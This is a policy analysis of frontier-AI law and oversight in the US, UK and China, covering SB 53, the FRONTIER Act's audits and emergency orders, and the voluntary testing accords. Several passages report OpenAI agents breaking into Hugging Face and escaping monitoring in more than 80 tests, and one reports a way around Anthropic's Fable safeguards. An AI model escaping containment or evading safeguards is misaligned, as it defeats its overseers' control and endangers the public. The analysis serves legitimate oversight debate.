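A developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report. Every report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and justify removing it.

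SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, the prohibition extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The company may not punish them for reporting, and they can sue if it does. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

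These rules matter because a disclosure law depends on information that only insiders have. If a company publishes a promise to monitor its agents at all times but turns monitoring off at weekends, the engineers who run the system will probably know first.

A large developer that breaks the rules on disclosure or its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. This is small compared with the EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover.

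### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also requires large developers to publish a framework and keep to it. The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which gives companies somewhat more reason not to treat the penalty as a running cost.

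Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California's SB 53 does not require audits. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they can decide how much those assessors do. An annual audit gives readers more reason to believe what a company publishes, though it will be some time before anyone can judge how thorough the Illinois audits are.

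### California's first big case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, expected to enforce the state's new AI laws. In late 2025 he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block. He opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and served the company with a subpoena around the start of October. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

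On 16 November California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under laws older than SB 53. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. SB 53 could still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, and a breach of another statute can make a practice unlawful. However, the case does not directly test SB 53's $1 million penalty.

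One reason may be that SB 53 fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently injured nobody. Bonta could instead argue that OpenAI broke its own published framework, but he would have to find a specific commitment that the company failed to keep.

The older laws bring smaller penalties. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, 80 of them would come to

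80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count violations differently, for instance by treating each misleading statement as one. The larger threat to OpenAI is the state's demand that it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. No court has ruled on any of this.

Four days before Bonta sued, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups filed a similar case, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. These private groups can't seek SB 53's penalties, which the legislature reserved for the attorney general.

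### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. They had published a much longer discussion draft in June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers at DLA Piper saw the influence of the California, New York and Illinois laws in that draft.

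The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides companies into three tiers and adds duties at each tier. Every company that has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer". It must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model and notify the government of critical safety incidents.

A frontier developer is "large" if, over the past 36 months, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer must also publish and comply with a framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the government, and report regularly on the risks of models it uses internally.

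A "very large" frontier developer is one that has had revenue of more than $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion over those 36 months. It must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether its safety practices are adequate.

The spending test would cover some companies that California's revenue test does not. An investor-funded laboratory that had spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned only $60 million would be a large developer under the federal bill, but would not face California's heavier duties. If it had earned nothing, it would not count as large under the federal bill, however much it had spent, because a company must pass both the bill's spending test and its revenue test.

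The bill would create a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to administer most of its provisions. Within 180 days the Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. The sponsors describe this rulemaking power as narrow, but a strict Under Secretary could probably use it to set something close to a technical standard. The federal bill therefore departs somewhat from the idea that developers alone should decide what their frameworks contain.

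Unlike California's law, the bill has no whistleblower section, although the June draft had one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### Following a framework and having a good one

In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while an IVO judges whether the framework and the developer's practice as a whole are good enough.

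A developer might test how well its models break into simulated hospital networks, and promise in its framework to place extra restrictions on any model that succeeds in more than 80 of 100 attempts. If a new model succeeds in 78 and the company releases it without the restrictions, an auditor who checks the test records will find that the company complied. The IVO can question whether a model with that success rate should be sold without restrictions at all.

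The two reviews can also disagree the other way round. Suppose the threshold is 20, the model succeeds in 25 attempts, and a manager releases it anyway because the company has a very good system for spotting and blocking criminal accounts. The auditor has to report a material deviation from the framework, but the IVO might still conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

The Hugging Face attack shows why both questions matter. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. An auditor could have objected to this only if OpenAI's framework promised such monitoring, while an IVO could have objected either way.

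#### The annual audit

Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the premises and take no copies. In its report, the auditor must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

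#### The IVO's assessment

An IVO reports at least every six months and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes before the government has seen it. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to say whether it considers that response adequate, and by day 30 the developer must send the government a report that includes this opinion. If the IVO later learns something that undermines its earlier finding, it must report the new information within seven days.

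The IVO judges the company against a standard that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, the condition is

*B* > *p* × *L*,

where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *L* the loss it would cause. If a model should bring benefits of $100 billion and the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, the risk is acceptable as long as its probability is below 5%. If the expected benefits double, the limit rises to 10%.

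Most people would probably find a 5% chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe alarming, and it is strange to allow a model to be more dangerous the more useful it is. The benefits and risks may also fall on different people. For example, a company's customers may save billions of dollars while hospital patients bear much of the danger. The bill doesn't require this exact calculation, so each IVO could decide whether to give extra weight to catastrophes or to harm that falls on outsiders.

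Each IVO also chooses its own tests. When it applies for a licence, it must submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate before granting the licence. Private bodies therefore set the technical standards, with the government's approval. Two IVOs could hold different developers to different standards, at least until the Under Secretary noticed the difference.

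An IVO can lose its licence if models it has verified fail to meet the standard. It can keep the licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a reason to report weaknesses.

If an IVO finds a framework inadequate, the developer doesn't automatically have to stop selling the model. The bill penalises a very large developer that fails to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to its report or publish a redacted version. It contains no express penalty for rejecting the IVO's recommendations, though the Under Secretary might be able to require corrective action through regulations. Without such a rule, a developer could respond to the criticism, publish it and keep selling the model, unless the danger was great enough for an emergency order.

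### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that concluded a model presents such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

The process would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there isn't time. The developer then has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order with adequate evidence and all the information behind it. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.

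A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If the developer waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing and the decision comes on day 40, the Secretary has five days left to issue the final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time. Except on constitutional claims, the developer can't go to court until the Secretary issues a final order. It then has to persuade a federal court in Washington that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

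The power could be broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. A court might well read the provision more narrowly, since the heading and the short deadlines suggest that the sponsors had emergencies in mind.

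Orders would also cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer could slightly fine-tune a suspended model and release it under another name. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

The penalties in California, New York and the federal bill compare as follows:

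| Law or bill | Main duties | Maximum civil penalty | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish transparency reports; report incidents | $1 million per violation | State attorney general |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Publish and follow a framework; publish transparency reports; report incidents | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general |
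| FRONTIER Act, disclosure and annual audits | Publish transparency reports and report incidents; large developers also publish and follow a framework and hire an auditor | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessments | Very large developers hire an IVO, give it access and respond to its findings | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General; state attorneys general who opt in |
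| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Obey the suspension or restriction | $10 million per violation per day | US Attorney General |

Because the federal bill sets its penalties per day, a developer that ignored its framework for 90 days could owe up to $90 million. Anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

### How far the bill has got

The FRONTIER Act was still a bill at the start of December 2026, and its sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, had changed it substantially since June. The June draft would have required licensed auditors to check every six months whether developers complied with their safety plans, and these rules would have expired after three years. In July the sponsors separated the compliance audit from the judgment of whether the plans were adequate and removed the expiry date.

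There is some public demand for such a law. Hendrix cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist calls the bill the most comprehensive and strongest federal proposal so far, but doubts that Congress will pass it without weakening it. Even some members of Congress who wanted regulation had opposed the June draft. The co-chairs of the House Commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

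Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which changed the politics of the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would require developers to report more kinds of safety incident and would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do most of the work of building their successors.

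The July bill would displace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. The rewrite would leave stricter state laws in force.

Trahan has little time in the current Congress, which ends in early January 2027. If the House and Senate don't pass the bill by then, she will have to reintroduce it. Her party would then control both houses, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

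### A weak plan, faithfully followed

A developer can comply with a disclosure law without making anyone safer if it commits to very little in its framework. For example, it could set a threshold that no model will reach for years, publish the framework and test every model against it.

The law may even reward vague commitments. Suppose one company promises to review its agents' actions every hour and misses a weekend, while another promises "appropriate monitoring" and checks once a month. The first has clearly broken its framework, but the second can argue that it has not, even though its monitoring is far worse. A sensible lawyer would advise both companies to use the vaguer wording. A company can also raise a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed it, since it has 30 days after the change to publish its reasons.

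Defenders of disclosure can reply that public promises create legal risks beyond the framework. California's case against OpenAI is the best example so far. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored its experimental tests, but it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state calls the company's safety promises deceptive. If the court agrees, other developers will have to be more careful about what they claim.

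This kind of liability works much better against broken promises than against weak ones. To prove deception, the state needs a statement specific enough to be false, and "appropriate monitoring" is hardly that specific. Companies that fear such a case could therefore write vaguer frameworks. Bonta's nuisance claim doesn't depend on a disclosure law, or on a promise in the same way.

A better defense against the charge that disclosures are vague is that readers can compare them. SB 53 requires large developers to address the same subjects in their frameworks, so a reader can see where one company gives a number and another says "appropriate". Journalists can ask why, and large customers can demand better terms. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that it "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. Good public records of how each laboratory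 tests its models would make that claim easier to check.

However, companies are hard to compare because they use different tests and can count the same results, such as refusals, in different ways. The most influential readers may also care least about harm to others. For example, a software company choosing a coding assistant wants one that is cheap and works well, and it would suffer little if the same model helped someone attack a hospital in another country.

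The OpenAI case also suggests that the public can lack a very important fact about a developer even when the state has a transparency law. According to NPR, California says the figure of more than 80 losses of control is higher than OpenAI has disclosed publicly. The figure came out through the attorney general's inquiry, after SB 53 had been in force for most of a year. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke SB 53, because the law doesn't require a developer to publish a count of every escape. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

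On balance, the objection is right about SB 53, and an annual compliance audit would not remove it, because an auditor who checks a company against a weak plan can still find the company compliant. The IVO assessment in the FRONTIER Act does address the objection, because an IVO can say that the plan itself is bad. But someone other than the developer then has to decide what is safe enough, and supporters of disclosure wanted to avoid writing that decision into law. If Congress wants the decision to affect what developers do, it should probably require very large developers to carry out an IVO's recommendations or persuade the Under Secretary that the recommendations are mistaken.

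## Voluntary commitments and government testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

Without a federal law like the FRONTIER Act, the White House has asked developers to cooperate. Developers may choose to give officials early access to new models, and six companies have promised to let outsiders audit their safety controls. The United Kingdom has relied on voluntary cooperation since 2023, and its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests a model only if the developer agrees.

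### The case for cooperation

One advantage of cooperation is speed. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, and two months later officials finished the testing framework it called for. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements could take six months, and Congress has to pass the bill first. Developers can release several models in that time, and any of them might be the first to give criminals serious help attacking a hospital's software.

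Cooperation also combines knowledge that neither side has alone. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. She agrees with OpenAI that the government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computers that no company can match. But it lacks access to the models, the newest testing methods and the people who build frontier systems. Developers may tell testers they trust which results worry their own staff, but may hand over only what the law requires if they fear a fine. Khan thinks the government could eventually acquire the missing skills and test models by itself, so she sees speed as the main reason to work with the companies.

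Standards can also change faster if they aren't binding. A federal agency revising a binding rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain the change. Officials running a voluntary test can replace it the week after a model gets full marks. However, as Khan points out, the slow procedure has benefits. Public comments make it harder for companies to shape rules in private, and a company can plan around a rule that won't change next month.

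### The executive order of June 2026

The White House first tried to issue the order in May and invited the heads of the leading laboratories to a signing ceremony. Trump called it off after last-minute phone calls, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) criticises this episode. The administration had also reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea (Roll Call, 2026).

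The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed order allows up to 30, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The full text of the order is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up the following process:

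1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that level.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
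4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

In the hospital example, the company that makes the records software could be a trusted partner. It could use the new model to find and fix the flaw before criminals had an equally good tool.

The NSA's threshold depends on what a model can do, whereas the EU and California start from training compute. A small model that is very good at hacking could therefore meet the NSA's threshold. But the order covers only cyber ability, so a model that is mediocre at hacking would not meet it, even if it could help a novice make a biological virus.

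The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. It also gives nobody a right to sue, so a developer would need some other law to challenge officials who kept its model for 50 days or favoured a rival's choice of partners.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was ready, as Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It met AI companies the next day to discuss the framework. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the public still could not read it. Companies didn't have to disclose whether they had taken part, and nobody had to publish the results. But OpenAI said it had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman,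 called the review "productive".

The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the framework on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. The government answered on 30 October by withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of these records. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages telling laboratories which trusted partners they may give a model to before release. The last is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on the legal authority for the framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

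The government's reasons for secrecy include national security and the confidentiality of the companies' customer lists. These are good reasons for keeping some of the material secret, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers too, but they are weaker reasons for hiding how the process works. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be grounds to classify the benchmark but sees none for hiding the programme's rules. Semafor reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework.

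In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on Protect Democracy's behalf that the process has no legal authority. That claim is probably too strong for the testing itself, because officials hardly need a special statute to examine a model that a company offers them. But they do need one to tell a company which customers it may serve, and the withheld messages to laboratories suggest they may be doing something close to that.

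The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking one of the main claims for voluntary testing, because they can't tell whether, or how often, officials have updated their tests since August.

### The White House Accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. Unlike the June order, which concerns what the government can learn about a model, the accord concerns what the companies do themselves. In the one-page document, the companies agreed to four layers of control, which Mondaq sets out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates.

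| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
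| External auditor | Independently assess whether the controls and monitoring work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors review the auditors' reports and make sure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The layers are meant to catch each other's mistakes, like the divided responsibilities in the EU's Code. If engineers switch off an alarm because it slows training, and the internal team keeps quiet, the auditor should find out and tell the directors.

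The auditor's job is closer to the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit than to an IVO's assessment, so a company with a weak plan could again do well in its audit. This is more likely because the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards. The companies will also meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually give auditors firmer criteria.

According to Mondaq, the Accord also lacks qualifications for auditors, a test of their independence and a duty to publish their reports. The December dates don't address these omissions, and they include no deadline for finishing an audit or fixing the problems it finds. A company could meet its commitments to hire an auditor and hold a board meeting by February 2027 without anyone having examined a model.

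Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The signatories left room for a later law, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February, just after the last of the Accord's dates.

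### Testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models under agreements separate from the June order. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology firm, counts five frontier laboratories with such agreements. Laboratories can decline testing because CAISI has no statutory power to demand a model or delay its release, though bills in Congress would change this.

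The order also leaves CAISI's role uncertain. It assigns the classified tests to the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, and mentions Commerce only as a department to consult. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the administration about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Sen. Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If those reports are right, the public has lost a source of independent results at a time when the government is adding secret tests.

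The government may be able to put more pressure on laboratories to take part without an act of Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposed that agencies buy AI only from companies that have completed testing and received approval for release. It also proposed requiring reports under the Defense Production Act, an older law that lets the President collect information from industry for national defence. The June order neither restricts agencies' purchases in this way nor requires such reports.

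### Section 5 of the FTC Act

A company that misleads people with a voluntary promise can face legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) generally treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

If one of the Accord's signatories told customers in February that an outside auditor had approved its safety controls, when the auditor had seen only half of them, the FTC would have a strong case. The case would be much weaker if the company admitted that it had missed the date for hiring an auditor, because the FTC would probably have to show that the promise was misleading when made. The Accord's wording doesn't help the FTC either, since the companies only "aim" to hold their board meetings by the end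 of January.

The FTC also generally can't impose a civil penalty for a first violation. It can order the company to stop and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. Section 5 mainly protects consumers, so it protects a customer who paid for a "fully audited" model better than a patient whose hospital has never heard of the developer.

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the commission will demand documents and testimony from executives. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

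### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, the government used a much stronger power to bar all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos is exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws, and Fable is a version with extra safeguards for public use.

According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted because a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, said it had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models.

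The ban covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for every customer, including Americans, to comply.

On 26 June the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on the release of these and future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Reuters saw (Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*). Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although the June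 order had created no approval process.

The Department of Commerce administered the controls, but neither Gold nor Xinhua names a statute as their legal basis. Commerce normally relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, which would explain why the order covered Anthropic's staff. The Act also exempts most export control decisions from the usual kind of court review. Anthropic complied, and the government lifted the order within three weeks, so no court decided whether letting a customer query a model over the internet counts as an export.

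It is unclear whether the order made anyone safer, because the government has not published the evidence that would settle the question. If Anthropic was right about its rivals' models, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to one of those. But the order closed a dangerous gap within days if the government was right, and it is not clear that any other federal law would have allowed the government to do so.

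The White House asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full public launch. The company said this should not become the normal procedure. Altman wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

UK AISI, created in 2023, is part of the British government's technology department. Its teams test frontier models, often before release, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. It tells developers what it finds so that they can improve their safeguards. Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes the institute as one of the best-resourced government testers in the world.

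No statute gives the institute a right to access models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, says its "trusted relationships" with developers let it test models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. For example, it tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

Those relationships now depend partly on the US government. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An American official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 and said that only a set of American organisations could use it. De Zoete acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to the model.

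A short delay may do little harm if British testers still get the model before criminals in Britain do. But the institute cannot legally require this, and a developer that has to choose will probably favor the White House over British testers.

A British law could make access for testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but its AI policy update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The government doesn't have to follow that recommendation, and without a law UK AISI continues to work by agreement.

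Even with a statute, Britain would have limited power over a model that its developer hadn't offered there. The developer could sell the model in America first and launch it in Britain months later. Attackers could then use it against British hospitals before British testers had seen it.

### Promises without penalties, pressure without limits

Critics of voluntary commitments object that nobody can enforce them. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's agents sometimes leave their test environment, and that fixing the problem would delay a launch by two months. The board committee reads the report and launches anyway. The Accord gives no official the power to intervene, and the public may never see the report. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but they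 can't do this well without seeing one another's audits. A later president could also drop the arrangement. Steidler, in *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*, welcomes the testing framework but warns that unless Congress acts, companies will eventually get around it or new executive orders will replace it.

The companies' cooperation in 2026, which defenders of the voluntary approach can cite, is little evidence of whether they would keep a promise without government pressure. OpenAI submitted Astra for review and held back GPT-5.6 when the White House asked, but it did both after the government had shown, with the order against Anthropic, what it could do to a developer's best products. Other lawyers writing for Mondaq had already suggested that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice, given the risk of national security scrutiny.

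The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries about that pressure. Its *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the Accord in many ways a positive step, but Cato objects that the companies' duties keep growing while nobody has defined the government's powers. No agency is clearly responsible for judging whether a company has kept its commitments, and no threshold defines a failure. Emil Michael, another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again against a company that doesn't "cooperate". A president could use the same power to punish a company whose model gave answers he considered "woke", even though the First Amendment may well protect those answers. Cato notes that the FTC already intends to treat ideological bias as a possible deceptive practice.

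Some critics on the left make a similar argument. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

Cato overstates parts of its case. It says the government acted against Anthropic with "little to no justification", but officials did give a reason, though a disputed one. It also says companies cannot turn to the courts. A company could still claim that an order violated its constitutional rights, though proving that officials acted out of spite would be hard if they never had to explain themselves. Cato is right on its main point. Anthropic promised to work with the government on future releases while its two best models were under export controls, and no public rule defines how much cooperation is enough.

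The two objections, that the government has too little power and that it has too much, are compatible because its real power has no fixed connection to the promises. A developer on good terms with the White House could skip its audit without consequence, while one that passed every audit could have its exports blocked for refusing to let the military use its model in some way.

A statute could address both problems by defining what companies must do and when officials may intervene. Democratic senators asked for one in August, arguing that a rigorous and predictable process for testing models needs a basis in law (Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are an example of how this might work. Had that procedure applied in June, the government could still have acted against Fable immediately, but Anthropic could have demanded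 a hearing at which the Commerce Secretary had to produce his evidence. He would also have had to show an imminent catastrophic risk, and a simple way around one model's safeguards might not have been enough.

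## Administrative control in China and framework laws in South Korea and Japan

Chinese officials can test an AI service before its launch without the developer's agreement, which American and British officials need. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to put it through a security assessment first, and officials can suspend the service later. South Korea and Japan have instead each passed a framework law on AI, and companies that ignore these laws face much milder consequences than they would in China.

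### Safety as part of public order in China

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and official documents rarely separate the two. They describe AI development as something the state must balance against security, which includes political stability, public order and the safety of individuals.

Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, covers harms to both society and individuals. A service must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state or promotes terrorism, and it must not harm anyone's health, reputation or privacy. Someone whom a chatbot falsely accused of murder could therefore complain to the same officials who watch for social unrest. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online content.

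Some of the Chinese instruments are binding and others are guidance:

| Instrument | Legal force | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Binding | Set content rules; require security assessment and filing for many public services |
| Security standard for generative AI | Formally voluntary, but important in the filing process | Sets tests for training data and answers |
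| Labelling rules (September 2025) | Binding | Require visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Binding | Adds an article on AI and raises fines for security failures |
| Rules on human-like AI services (July 2026) | Binding | Regulate services that imitate people and form emotional ties with users |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (September 2025) | Guidance | Lists risks, including weapons and loss of control, and suggests safeguards |

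The filing duty applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. The company assesses its own service and sends the results to the provincial branch of the CAC, which tests the service before passing the file to the national office. Officials call this "filing" rather than licensing, but in practice the company can't launch the service until the filing is complete.

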